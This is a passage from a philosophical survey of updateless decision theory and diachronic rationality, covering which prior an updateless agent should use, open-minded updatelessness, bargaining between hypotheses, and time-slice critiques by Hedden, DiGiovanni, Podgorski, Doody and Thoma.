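Even an agent who never had a chance to commit herself can ask which plan she would have ranked best beforehand. But her beliefs from before she saw Omega's coin land tails favour a different plan from her beliefs afterwards. Telling her to be consistent with her earlier self doesn't help unless she knows which earlier beliefs to use.

### Four candidates

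Cohesive decision theory ranks strategies by the agent's initial credences, and Meacham considers three meanings of that term. The first is the earliest probabilities she ever had. He finds this uncomfortable because it seems arbitrary to favour her first probabilities over, say, her last. He is more attracted to the second, which he calls her ur-priors, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Objective Bayesians think everyone has the same ur-priors, while subjective Bayesians think they can differ from person to person. The third, which the philosopher Dennis Whitcomb suggested to him, is the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

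A fourth candidate is what the agent believes at some chosen later date. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a 2025 LessWrong post on updateless decision theory (UDT), considers a date shortly after the agent comes into existence, when it knows the basic facts about its universe. According to the post, updateless decision theorists disagree about how far back to go. On the strongest view, the agent should go back to before its creation, in case someone studied its code when deciding whether to create it.

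These candidates can lead to opposite advice, as a variation on one of Meacham's cases shows. It again uses Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, with $1,000 in box A and either $1,000,000 or nothing in box B. In this variation, the agent has known that B is full for as long as she has had beliefs, but someone with no evidence ought to expect the predictor to be right 99% of the time. The evidential version of cohesive decision theory then gives these values.

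| Beliefs used to judge the plan | Take B alone if it is full | Take both if B is full |
|---|---|---|
| Her first credences | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Her ur-priors | $990,010 | $11,000 |

Her first credences favour taking both boxes, while her ur-priors favour taking only B. Her credences at any later date favour the same choice as her first ones, since she has always known what the box holds. An ideal subject's advice depends on whether being "in her situation" includes being born with this knowledge.

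Meacham points out a defect in initial credences like hers. If she knows how reliable the predictor is, her certainty about the box conflicts with the principle that credences should match known chances. One can then blame a poor result on her initial credences instead of her decision rule. This counts in favour of ur-priors but doesn't settle what they are. The demand for consistency doesn't settle it either, because an agent who always uses the same ur-prior meets that demand, whichever one it is.

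### When the prior is wrong

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism* also argues, more generally, that a prior is just a mistaken belief unless it captures something about reality. A mistaken prior often does little lasting harm to agents who update, because people with different but reasonable priors tend to agree as they learn more. An updateless agent sees the same evidence but keeps judging her plans by the prior.

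A bad prior causes her no special trouble in problems like the umbrella one, where planning and updating agree. The trouble arises when her response to what she sees also affects her payoff in a possibility that the evidence has ruled out.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives the example of an agent whose prior assigns a 50% chance each to living on Earth and living in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful choice for its own sake and greatly reward anyone whose policy is to choose that way everywhere else. The agent in fact lives on Earth, where Omega asks her for $100.

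Let *p* be the prior probability of Lizard World and *R* the lizards' reward in dollars. A policy of paying Omega gains $4,950 on average on Earth and forfeits *R* in Lizard World, so the updateless agent refuses if *pR* is greater than (1 − *p*) × $4,950. If *p* is 50%, any reward above $4,950 is enough to make her refuse. If *p* is one in a thousand, the reward has to be above about $4.95 million. Because *p* is a prior probability, it stays the same however much evidence she gathers that she lives on Earth. An updating agent can also be misled by a far-fetched possibility, but drops it once her evidence rules it out.

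This difficulty is easy to miss in textbook problems because they assume that the agent's prior matches the problem description. Demski argues that a realistic agent has to learn which problem it faces, and so must start with a broad prior that gives some weight to many strange worlds.

### Paying every week for the same toss

In Demski's main example, nothing is wrong with the prior. Omega asks the agent for $100 because its fair coin landed tails, and she pays. The next week Omega makes the same request, based on the same toss, and says it will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 in every week for which it predicted she would pay if the coin landed tails.

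Each payment is worth $4,950 by the prior, and the hundredth is worth as much as the first. After a hundred payments, she has paid $10,000 for the sake of $1,000,000 that she would have received if the coin had landed heads. The payments never end, so Demski assumes that she discounts later ones to keep the totals finite. A standard updateless agent keeps paying forever. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week.

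That feeling is weak evidence by itself. If it is right to pay once, the same calculation supports every later payment, and someone who feels foolish in week 100 may only be tired of a policy that was always going to cost money on tails. But the example shows that experience can do little to correct her. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, she would collect $10,000 about half the time and could see that her policy worked. With a single toss she never sees any return, so if her 50% estimate had been a mistake, nothing that happened to her would reveal it.

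### Being updateless about mathematics

An agent with limited time can be uncertain about a mathematical fact even though, unlike a coin flip, it could not have turned out otherwise. She might assign 50% probability to some distant binary digit of π being 0, and Omega could use that digit in place of the coin. Demski's example has a second version, in which Omega uses the same digit every week.

An agent is updateless about logical facts if she keeps judging plans by the probabilities she had before she worked those facts out. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism* attributes this approach to Dai's theory and objects that an agent could then follow a stupid strategy forever because she was once wrong about mathematics.

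For example, suppose she once gave a probability of 2% to 91 being a prime number. Omega tells her that if 91 had been prime, it would have given her $10,000 a week, provided that she would pay $100 a week on finding that it wasn't. By her old probabilities, paying is worth

0.02 × $10,000 − 0.98 × $100 = $102 a week.

She has since worked out that 91 is 7 × 13. But if she is updateless about arithmetic, she still includes the 2% in her calculation, and she pays every week because of a case that was never possible.

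The argument from consistency applies to this case exactly as it does to the coin. Before she did the multiplication, she would have wanted to commit to paying, for the same reason as before a coin toss. Someone who keeps her prior about coins but updates on arithmetic is therefore inconsistent with her earlier self, who hadn't yet done the multiplication.

Some people accept that drawback. A commenter on Demski's post recommends keeping the prior about physics while updating on logic. A commenter on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) proposes that an agent update on what it computes but not on what it observes, so that it never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Such an agent would lose money if Omega often based its offers on digits of π, but the commenter doesn't see why such offers would be common.

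Soto replies that no sharp line separates the two kinds of information, and cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who attacked the distinction between truths of logic or meaning and truths about the world. The commenter finds the line clear enough, since an agent's internal calculations are different from what reaches it through its senses. Soto also worries that agents that ignore the line might take advantage of agents that respect it, and this worry is harder to answer.

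### Open-minded updatelessness

A prior can also be bad because it leaves something out. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents who haven't thought of every relevant possibility when they make their plans. It illustrates the problem with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve.

The other driver moves first, after perfectly predicting how Alice would respond to each of his moves. Alice gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. He swerves if he foresees that she would dare whatever he did, but dares if he foresees that she would swerve in response. Alice's best plan is therefore to dare whatever he does.

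Now suppose there is a probability *p* that the other driver is crazy and dares whatever he foresees.

| Alice's plan | Normal driver | Crazy driver | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10*p* |
| Swerve if he dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She should plan to swerve if *p* is above one tenth. But suppose she didn't consider crazy drivers when she made her plan. She plans to always dare and is sure that he will swerve. Then he dares, and she realizes for the first time that he might be crazy.

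A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new possibility of a crazy driver and dares as planned. An open-minded one asks what probability she should have given it at the start, and follows the plan that is best under this revised prior. If she settles on one half, always daring is worth −5, so she swerves.

This still differs from ordinary updating. If she decides that the right starting probability was 5%, always daring is worth −0.5 and remains the best plan. A normal driver would have swerved if her policy was always to dare, so a driver who dares must be crazy. She follows the plan anyway, crashes and loses 10, whereas an updating agent would swerve and lose only 1.

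Other people can also exploit an open-minded agent. If a normal driver foresees that Alice would swerve at the thought of crazy drivers, the driver can dare in order to make her think of them. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 against the same driver. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no rule can both follow the plan that the revised prior ranks highest and be safe from such exploitation. They describe a compromise that keeps the old plan whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable, but they prefer to accept the exploitability. If *p* is one half, the compromise has Alice dare, which is worth −5 instead of −1.

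The advice depends heavily on the revised prior, and Macé and colleagues leave open how she should set it. One popular proposal is that the possibilities she already knew about should keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Pettigrew gives a counterexample in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* Someone thinks Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. She then discovers that there are two kinds of liberal. She has no information about how common any of the four positions is, so she gives each a probability of one quarter. This seems reasonable, but it makes Jan twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, when the two were equally likely before.

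Pettigrew also takes several arguments that all support conditioning on new evidence and applies them to new possibilities. There, the arguments support different rules, one of which allows any response. He concludes that rationality constrains our response to a new possibility much less than our response to new evidence. If he is right, Alice might reasonably settle on 5% or on 50%, and so might reasonably dare or swerve.

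Thinking of new possibilities wouldn't end the weekly payments either, because the agent knew from the start that the coin could land tails. One of the people who first formulated open-minded updatelessness commented on Demski's post that they also meant to let an agent revise her prior by reflecting on how to set priors. Such reflection might well remove the 2% she once gave to 91 being prime, but it is less clear why it would change the 50% she gave to a fair coin landing tails.

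### Uncertainty about the right prior

Demski defends open-mindedness on broader grounds, in an imagined dialogue with a critic. The critic says that an updateless agent gives up what looks best in her present circumstances only when she has a good reason, which is a larger gain in some other possibility. Demski answers that the reason her prior gives her may not be a good one. The critic replies that an agent must trust her own prior because it is her most accurate description of reality. But people often expect someone else's beliefs, or their own later beliefs, to be more accurate than their current ones, even without knowing in detail what those beliefs are.

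Demski then asks what prior designers should give an updateless AI. The critic answers that they should give it the human prior. Suppose the designers have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, and the AI could find out which is correct. If it stayed updateless about which is correct, it would always act on an equal mixture of the two, which might be catastrophic judged by the correct one. Even the critic agrees that the AI should update here. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

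He states one requirement more exactly and calls it Eventual Learning. Under it, the agent always follows the plan that was best by her beliefs at some earlier date, and this date moves forward without limit as time passes. Suppose she always uses her beliefs from a year ago. When Omega asks about a coin it tossed last week, she pays, because a year ago she gave heads a probability of one half. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, she keeps paying whenever it lands tails. If Omega asks about the same toss every week, she pays for 52 weeks and then stops, having spent $5,200.

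Demski offers this requirement mainly to show how easily an updateless agent can fail to learn, and he doesn't firmly endorse it. The requirement brings back the original conflict. Before the toss, the agent can foresee that she will stop paying after a year. She values each later payment at $4,950 (ignoring discounting), so she would pay to bind herself to continue.

She could avoid this by staying updateless with a prior that rules out such endless links between possibilities. The critic objects that she would be deluding herself unless reality also rules them out, and Demski concedes, for now, that reality doesn't.

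### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) makes a more definite proposal. Suppose designers know that people ultimately value either puppies or rainbows, and the designers think the two are equally likely. They build a powerful AI that will quickly find out which one people value. A universe of rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows, and a universe of puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies.

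If people care only about their own universe, an updateless AI makes whatever they turn out to value, which is worth 95 on average. But they may care just as much about what the AI would have made in the other case.

| The AI's policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

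An updateless AI now makes rainbows even after it discovers that people want puppies. To fix this, Demski proposes treating the two hypotheses like parties to a negotiation. If they reach no agreement, the AI does what an updating agent would do, which here is to make what people value. Otherwise it picks the policy with the largest product of the two hypotheses' gains over that fallback (the Nash bargaining solution). In this example neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses, so the AI keeps to the fallback and makes puppies if people want them.

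The chosen policy still maximises expected utility under some prior, which Demski calls the "fair" prior, but not under the agent's starting prior, which he calls "honest". He admits that the bargaining method works badly when every policy that does better under one hypothesis does worse under another, because then no policy can gain under both and the product of gains is always zero.

A commenter objects that if people care equally about both cases, the AI should make only rainbows, which are easier to make. Demski answers that the even odds describe the designers' uncertainty about values that people already have, and that bargaining does better by those values, whatever they are. With these figures, that is true only against the worst outcome of each other policy. Bargaining never does worse than an updating AI would, but if people value rainbows, they get 100 from bargaining and would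 have got 200 from an AI that always made rainbows.

Bargaining also has trouble with the case that first motivated updateless choice. Without a deal, the agent refuses to pay. If the two sides of Omega's coin count as separate hypotheses, the tails side would lose $100 by paying and gain nothing in return, so there is no deal and the agent refuses even the first request. She would pay only if a fair coin counted as a single hypothesis, so her choice depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses.

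Demski's earlier post showed how a bargain might support paying some of the time. An agent has $500, and Omega will ask her for $100 five times, each time based on the same coin toss. She maximises the product of her final wealth on heads and her final wealth on tails. Paying twice gives $20,500 × $300, or 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million, and paying all five times gives zero, so she pays twice. But this assumes that the heads side and the tails side would each end up with nothing if they failed to agree. If the tails side could keep its $500, as it could under the later proposal, it would have no reason to give up any of it.

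### Commitment against learning

Soto doubts that any version of updatelessness can avoid this kind of difficulty. If an agent lets a later act depend on a piece of information, she can respond well to what she finds, but others may exploit the way she responds. If she fixes the act regardless, they can't exploit her in this way, but she may act badly in circumstances she misjudged. Alice faces this choice in Chicken. Swerving whenever the other driver dares saves her from a crash with the crazy driver, but it also encourages the normal driver to dare.

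Yudkowsky objected in a comment on Soto's post that updateless agents never need to avoid information. For them, learning means reacting to news as their past selves would have wanted. Soto accepts this description but says the difficulty remains, because the past self has to decide in advance which acts should depend on which news, and she has only her prior to go by. Soto sees no general rule for deciding this that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs.

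The choice of prior matters most when several updateless agents meet. Suppose two drivers in Chicken each start out thinking the other will probably give way to a committed driver. Each commits to not swerving before learning anything about the other, and they crash. Soto grants that if an agent simply wants to maximise expected utility under a given prior, updatelessness is exactly what she needs. But he objects that agents with priors like these would probably do worse on average in complicated environments. A defender can answer that such agents have bad priors, but she still has to say which prior to use.

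### Does a revised prior keep the agent consistent?

Before the game, Alice ranked the plan of always daring highest. When she swerves after thinking of crazy drivers, she departs from that plan, so she is dynamically inconsistent by the usual definition. Macé and colleagues agree. They describe the closed-minded approach as the dynamically consistent one but reject it.

Alice may still avoid foreseeable regret. She couldn't have wished in advance not to swerve at the thought of a crazy driver, because that thought hadn't occurred to her. The argument against updateful agents was that they foresee the conflict, which Alice doesn't. But this defence fails if she knows that she is open-minded and expects other people to exploit it. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that an open-minded agent might then want to make herself closed-minded, for example because other drivers can predict a fixed policy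 more easily and so take it more seriously.

Demski's critic similarly argues that an agent who updates at all has a reason to rewrite herself so that she no longer does. Demski replied in 2024 that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that an updateless agent would keep its own way of choosing. He added that one with a broad prior would probably change itself out of ignorance. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch proofs that some updateless agents would keep their way of choosing under certain conditions. Even a complete proof would not show that the prior these agents keep is a good one.

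Open-minded updatelessness does keep a different kind of consistency, because Alice acts on the plan that ranks highest by the beliefs she now thinks she should have had at the start. Similarly, under existing updateless theories, an agent who first hears of Omega's game after the toss has to follow a ranking she never made. But that ranking at least uses probabilities she had, or could have worked out from those she had. Alice's revised prior includes a possibility she had never considered, and if Pettigrew is right, her old probabilities may do little to determine the new ones.

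If an agent may revise her prior for any reason, the requirement of consistency becomes empty. If she sees Omega's coin land tails, she could say that she should have been certain of tails from the start. Refusing to pay would then be the best plan by her revised prior, and every updating agent would count as consistent. The demand for consistency doesn't itself prevent this, so a defender of open-mindedness needs a further rule that separates discovering a new possibility, or a mistake in how she set her prior, from learning how things turned out.

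## Does a later self owe anything to an earlier self's plan?

The question of which earlier beliefs an agent should use matters only if she should be consistent with an earlier self at all. Some philosophers deny that she should. They think an agent can choose rationally at every moment and still make choices that work against one another over time. If they are right, the argument for updateless choice loses its most important premise, that someone who foresees making a choice she would pay to prevent has a faulty way of choosing.

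### Rationality one moment at a time

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, defends time-slice rationality, the view that what a person should believe or do at a given moment depends only on her mental state at that moment. Her past plans therefore count only through what she now remembers, believes and wants. Hedden's main reason is that it seems wrong to criticise someone for a failing she was in no position to notice.

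He illustrates the view with Parfit's case of a Russian nobleman, who is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. The nobleman will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20 he can sign a contract that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give the other $50,000 to right-wing causes. If he makes both gifts, their effects cancel out.

| Gifts he makes | His ranking at 20 | His ranking at 60 |
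|---|---|---|
| Left only | Best | Worst |
| Neither | Second | Second |
| Both | Third | Third |
| Right only | Worst | Best |

At 20, he prefers to sign regardless of what he will do later, and at 60, he prefers to give to the right regardless of what he did earlier. He therefore makes both gifts, losing the money and gaining no influence, although at both ages he would prefer making neither gift to making both. Hedden calls such a sequence of acts tragic because at every point the agent prefers another available sequence. He compares it to a prisoner's dilemma in which the prisoners are the same man at 20 and at 60.

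Hedden argues that only present decisions are options, so he rejects an argument that treats a sequence of acts as something a person can choose. According to that argument, the nobleman ought to sign, ought to give at 60, and ought not to do both, so he is bound to do something wrong and his preferences are irrational.

Hedden's argument starts from a hiker who reaches a swollen creek. She could in fact get across, and crossing would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. It would be odd to call her irrational for looking for another route, so an option must be something that she can do and that she believes is fully under her control. Now suppose a second hiker has exactly the same beliefs and desires but could not get across. It would also be odd if one of them rationally ought to wade in and the other ought to go home, so their options must depend only on what they believe and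 want. Hedden thinks only decisions meet all these conditions. At 20, the nobleman can decide to sign now and give nothing later, but he cannot carry out the whole sequence at that age.

How good this decision is depends on what he expects it to achieve. If he believes that he will do at 60 whatever he now resolves to do, he should resolve to give nothing to the right, and it would be irrational to sign without deciding what he will do at 60. If he believes that his resolution will have no effect by then, he can rationally sign at 20 and give at 60. He then gets a result he dislikes at both ages, although neither decision was irrational.

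Hedden doesn't defend every preference that leads to such results. Someone might prefer apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple. After three trades at 10 cents each, she has the pies she started with and 30 cents less. Hedden suggests that her preferences are irrational for a reason separate from the loss, since she can't have more reason to want apple than blueberry, blueberry than cherry, and cherry than apple. He notes that philosophers often treat a foreseeable loss as proof of irrationality in cases like this but hesitate to say the same about Eve and Satan's apple. If the loss doesn't prove irrationality, a defender of updateless choice also needs a separate reason to fault the agent who refuses Omega.

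Hedden also applies his argument to Dutch books spread over time in its published version, *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2015). So defenders of updating can't reject the argument from consistency on Hedden's grounds and still rely on the Dutch book argument for conditioning.

Hedden's account of options doesn't favour updating in Omega's game either. When Omega asks for the $100, paying is a decision the agent can make at that moment, and an updateless agent makes it. On Hedden's account, rationality applies only to present decisions, but the account doesn't specify which probabilities the agent should use in making them.

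### Two people with one bank account

The philosopher David Christensen had made a related objection in 1991 by comparing one person over time with a married couple. Easwaran and Stern quote his example in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. A husband and wife are out shopping. He gives rain a probability of 25% and she gives it 50%. A bookie offers each of them a bet that is fair by their own probabilities, and both accept.

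| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Husband's bet | −$3 | +$1 |
| Wife's bet | +$2 | −$2 |
| Together | −$1 | −$1 |

The couple lose $1 whatever the weather. Christensen thinks two people can reasonably disagree about rain, even if they share a bank account, so their loss doesn't show that either is irrational. He concludes that a similar loss doesn't show irrationality when one person's opinions change over time.

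The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom replied that it would be irrational for a couple to keep losing money this way when they could easily talk to each other first. He discusses large investments with his own wife for this reason.

Easwaran and Stern agree with Christensen that no general rule requires different people, or one person at different times, to have matching beliefs. But they think there is rational pressure to match when those involved share a goal and can coordinate. In the car park, the couple's opinions about rain serve no joint purpose, and few couples need to guard against a bookie who would exploit their disagreement. Inside the shop, they are buying dinner together. If she expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while he expects rain and buys meat for a roast, they waste money and perhaps spoil the meal. They should have agreed on a forecast or bought something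 that suits either kind of weather, such as pasta.

Both conditions matter. Easwaran and Stern describe a billionaire who wants a politician's party to do well but cannot legally discuss strategy with him. If their separate gambles on the stock market leave the party worse off whatever happens, neither man is irrational, because they had no lawful way to coordinate.

A person's time slices usually share goals and can coordinate through memory and intention, but not always. Saul's values changed on the road to Damascus, so he might reasonably regard his earlier self as a competitor. Someone who drank too much last night may not remember what she learned then. Easwaran and Stern therefore think that the pressure to be consistent over time varies in strength and is sometimes absent.

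On Easwaran and Stern's account, an agent who hears Omega's rules before the toss may be under some pressure to keep to a plan of paying. She wants money both before and after the toss, and her earlier and later selves can coordinate if her resolutions influence what she does later. In Nesov's original case, she first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so her two selves share a goal but have no chance to coordinate, like the billionaire and the politician. One could answer that she might have adopted a general rule for games she hadn't heard of. Whether that is enough depends on how broadly one reads "could have coordinated", and Easwaran and Stern allow both a broad reading, on which it is, and a narrow one, on which it isn't.

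Even with advance notice, the comparison is imperfect. Both members of the couple agree that two clashing dinners are a bad result, but an agent who refuses to pay Omega after the coin lands tails has done badly only by the ranking she had before the toss.

Meacham describes cohesive decision theory as a way to coordinate one agent's acts at different times, and he sketches an extension to different agents. In the extension, a strategy lists an act for every possible agent in every decision problem, and each agent does her part in the strategy that she ranks highest. The husband and wife would then not both accept the bookie's offers. Anyone who finds this too demanding for a couple needs to explain why it isn't too demanding for a single person's time slices. The obvious explanation, that memory and intention connect a person's time slices, doesn't help updateless agents much, because they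 follow the best plan even if they never made or remembered it.

### What an intention can do

A blog post by DiGiovanni applies time-slice rationality to updateless choice. Suppose an agent hears about Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes on Monday, before the predictor has examined her. She would like to be someone who takes only one box, but when she sees the boxes on Tuesday, the million is there and she would gain by taking both.

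DiGiovanni treats the Monday self and the Tuesday self as two decision-makers with shared values and different evidence. If the Monday self can bind the Tuesday self to taking one box, she should. But merely intending to take one box neither binds nor obliges the Tuesday self to do it, just as declaring support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to obey it. The Tuesday self wants the million too, but she can already see it, and nothing she does can make it more likely to be there.

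People do carry out many of their intentions. DiGiovanni thinks this is usually because nothing relevant changes in the meantime or because the intention already settles what the person will do. In other cases, the earlier self gives the later one new motives. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym may find it easier to exercise than to go home, and someone who has promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it. He finds it hard to imagine feeling worse about taking an extra $1,000 in plain view. This is a claim about psychology, and people may differ. If someone's intentions did settle her later choices, DiGiovanni would advise her to form the intention to take one box, but he would explain its value by her power to bind herself, so she wouldn't need a theory of updateless choice.

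DiGiovanni gives a similar answer about Parfit's hitchhiker. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had asked why a traveller who would set up a costly scheme to force herself to pay shouldn't just pay instead. DiGiovanni asks us to imagine that the traveller's mother, who values her child's survival as much as the traveller does, meets her and the driver in the city. The driver, who is too frail to hurt anyone, demands that the mother burn $5. Her child is already safe, so she has no reason to do it.

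The comparison leaves out what makes the original case difficult. The driver rescued the traveller because he foresaw that she would pay, but he made no forecast about her mother. If he rescued only people whose mothers would later burn $5, it would be less obvious that the mother should refuse.

DiGiovanni accepts that an agent may have good reason to convince herself that updateless choice is rational. If believing this on Monday leads her to take one box on Tuesday, she gets rich. But a useful belief can still be false, and he thinks this one isn't useful in some of the cases where people apply it. He objects when writers use updatelessness to support views about self-locating belief even in cases where no earlier self existed who could have wanted to bind the later one. He has a similar doubt about being updateless about logic. He also worries that people overestimate how binding their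 intentions are and give up real benefits as if they had made a commitment, when they could have decided otherwise.

DiGiovanni's criticism doesn't depend on CDT. A comment on his post describes a version of functional decision theory for time slices. Its followers would take one box when they can't see inside, because the prediction depends on the same calculation as their choice. They would take both boxes once they can see the money, and would refuse to pay Omega after tails. Someone can therefore accept functional decision theory's account of prediction and still reject updatelessness.

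### Who is begging the question?

A defender of updateless choice may say that on Tuesday the agent is choosing a policy, and that the policy of taking one box makes the most money. DiGiovanni replies that this is true only when the policy is judged by the agent's prior, from before she knew what the boxes contained. The agent now knows, so a defender who still judges her choice by the prior has assumed that updateless choice is correct.

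In defending initial credences, Meacham makes the same charge against the critics, who take "reasonable" to mean best by the agent's current credences. DiGiovanni's argument is open to this reply because he holds that the Tuesday self should do what is best from her own perspective. That perspective includes everything she knows about the predictor and the probabilities she started with. Both sides can agree on all of this and still disagree about which probabilities should guide her choice.

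Time-slice rationality doesn't settle the disagreement. Someone who follows Meacham's second formula relies only on her present utilities and opinions, as Hedden requires, and she still pays Omega. To rule this out, a critic must also assume that an agent should judge her acts by her current probabilities, an assumption that defenders of updateless choice reject.

But the two charges aren't equally serious. The argument from consistency is meant to persuade people who update, and it fails if one of its premises is plausible only to people who already accept its conclusion. A critic can decline to accept the argument without proving her own premise, but she would have to prove it to show that updateless choice is irrational.

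A neutral way to compare choices would not first decide between the earlier probabilities and the later ones. One possibility is Demski's test, which a choice fails if some alternative would be better from every point of view the agent occupies. The nobleman's two gifts fail it. Hedden denies that such a loss makes anyone irrational, but he can agree that it is a loss. Refusing Omega passes, so the test doesn't settle the case that most clearly separates updateless choice from its rivals.

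Both sides can also use Meacham's comparison of intuitions about many cases without first accepting the other's definition of "reasonable". But intuitions conflict most about the cases where the theories disagree. An appeal to intuitions also doesn't assume that rationality requires consistency, so it would replace the argument from consistency rather than repair it.

### Requirements on reasoning

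Some of Hedden's critics argue that rational requirements can apply over time. *A Reply to the Synchronist* (Podgorski 2016) examines a later paper in which Hedden argues that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly given one's perspective. An agent's perspective at a moment consists of her mental states at that moment, so Hedden infers that those states alone determine what she should believe then.

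Podgorski accepts this much but compares the further conclusion that rationality makes no demands over time to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. Zeno observed that an arrow doesn't move at any single instant and concluded that it never moves, overlooking that motion takes place over an interval. Similarly, nobody can disobey the order "Don't move!" at a single instant. Reasoning also takes time, so it may have to meet requirements that nobody could break at a single instant.

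In Podgorski's example, his friend Minnie lies about all her promises except those she makes on the thirteenth of the month, which she is too superstitious to break. On the thirteenth, she promises to come to his party. He begins to form a belief about whether she will come, but forgets the date at the exact instant he finishes, so his evidence at that instant suggests that she will stay away. Podgorski thinks it is still rational for him to form the belief that she will come, because his evidence supported it while he was reasoning.

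Podgorski also thinks time-slice theorists struggle to explain what is wrong with someone whose opinions swing wildly for no reason, since each opinion might be reasonable at the time. Hedden answers that any body of evidence supports only one set of beliefs, so a rational person's beliefs change only when her evidence does. Podgorski points out that this claim about evidence is very controversial. He adds that if a person's evidence includes what she believes or knows, wild swings in her beliefs could change her evidence too.

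These points make it harder to claim that rationality never applies over time, but they don't establish a duty to follow old plans. Podgorski relies on his earlier evidence about Minnie because it was better than what he has left, but the agent who sees tails has all her earlier evidence and more. Unlike the wild swings, her change of mind also has an obvious cause.

Podgorski's requirements apply to continuous processes in which one mental state causes another. If an agent plans before the coin toss to pay, and later pays because of that plan, one might count the planning and paying as a single process and assess it as a whole, which would give some support to resolute choice. But someone who first hears of the game after the coin lands tails has no such process to complete, so the requirements give her no reason to be updateless.

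### Why inconsistency looks foolish

Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, asks why there would seem to be rational requirements over time if there were none, and compares two game shows. He takes no side on whether there are such requirements.

In one game show, a contestant knows that box A holds a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. She puts a $50 voucher in one of the boxes, then chooses a box to take home. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher in B. Then she starts thinking about how much fun skiing would be, and takes A without the voucher. In the other show, she slightly prefers a ranch holiday to a cruise. A die roll gave the ranch a five-in-six chance of being in B, so she puts the voucher there. She then learns that the ranch is in A, and takes A without the voucher.

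Both contestants miss out on $50. Each may have chosen rationally at every step, since it makes sense to put the voucher in the box she thinks she is more likely to take. But most people judge the skier more harshly. Doody's explanation is that the skier could have hidden her change of mind by taking the beach holiday, whereas the other contestant could not have hidden her bad luck.

He suggests that people have a lasting desire to tell a flattering and believable story about themselves. This desire may have developed because humans depend on cooperation, and someone who seems fickle or unlucky makes a less attractive partner. But people now have it for its own sake, much as they enjoy a sweetener that contains no sugar. This desire gives the skier a reason to take box B when she chooses, so time-slice rationality can explain why she seems to have made a mistake.

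If Doody is right, the feeling that an inconsistent agent has blundered is weak evidence that rationality requires consistency, because the feeling might come from how her behaviour would look to others. Rationality might still require consistency, since people can have a social motive for believing something true. The point matters for counterfactual mugging, where the agent usually cares only about money. Doody thinks we shouldn't fully trust our intuitions about such agents, because we find it hard to set aside a desire we can't help having.

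### Consistency for those who want it

In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) also connects these requirements with what agents want. She examines instrumental rationality, which means taking the best means to one's ends. Decision theorists usually take it to require, among other things, separability, transitive preferences (which rule out circles like the one with the pies) and choosing what one most prefers. They often defend separability and transitivity with money pumps and similar arguments from sure loss.

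Thoma argues that these defences rest on a confusion between two standards for judging an agent's acts. Decision theorists usually judge them by her preferences among whole outcomes or gambles, and by this standard the arguments from sure loss fail. The arguments are more convincing if the standard is her more basic desires, such as wanting to keep her money, but then she has other ways to avoid the loss. The woman with the pies could keep her circular preferences and refuse to act on one of them at the crucial moment, or change them briefly. These remedies are unsatisfactory only if she also wants her choice dispositions to be stable over time and across situations. Thoma concludes that the standard requirements bind only agents who have this desire.

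Her conclusion is a problem for both sides of the dispute about Omega. An updateless agent violates separability by paying, but critics can't call this irrational in general if separability binds only some agents. The argument from consistency would probably need the same restriction, because it also starts from a foreseeable loss. An agent who wants to be steady might then have a reason to carry out her plan to pay, but the same desire would commit her to separability, which requires her to refuse. An agent who wants only money has no desire for steadiness, so an appeal to consistency would give her no reason to pay.

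## Is it rational to accept a known loss for a gain that did not happen?

One can also judge a decision rule by the choices it requires. Updateless choice sometimes makes the agent herself richer, but it can also require her to give up money, or even her life, for the sake of something she knows did not happen.

### Who receives the gain

Demski (2018) separates these two results in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. His example of the first is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem that goes back to a 2011 post, *Example decision theory problem*.

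In this version, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so she can simulate it and learn its forecast before she chooses. Whatever the forecast, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more, so she takes both. The predictor can't simulate her in full, but it can work out that someone who checks the forecast first will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty and she gets $1,000. If she had decided to take only the opaque box without running the simulation, the predictor could have foreseen that too, and she would have got $1,000,000.

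*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a similar game. A human and an agent who can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. Suppose the agent works out the human's number and claims whatever is left. A human who expects this will write 9, which leaves the agent 1. If the agent were certain to write 9 regardless of the human's number, a human who knew this would write 1.

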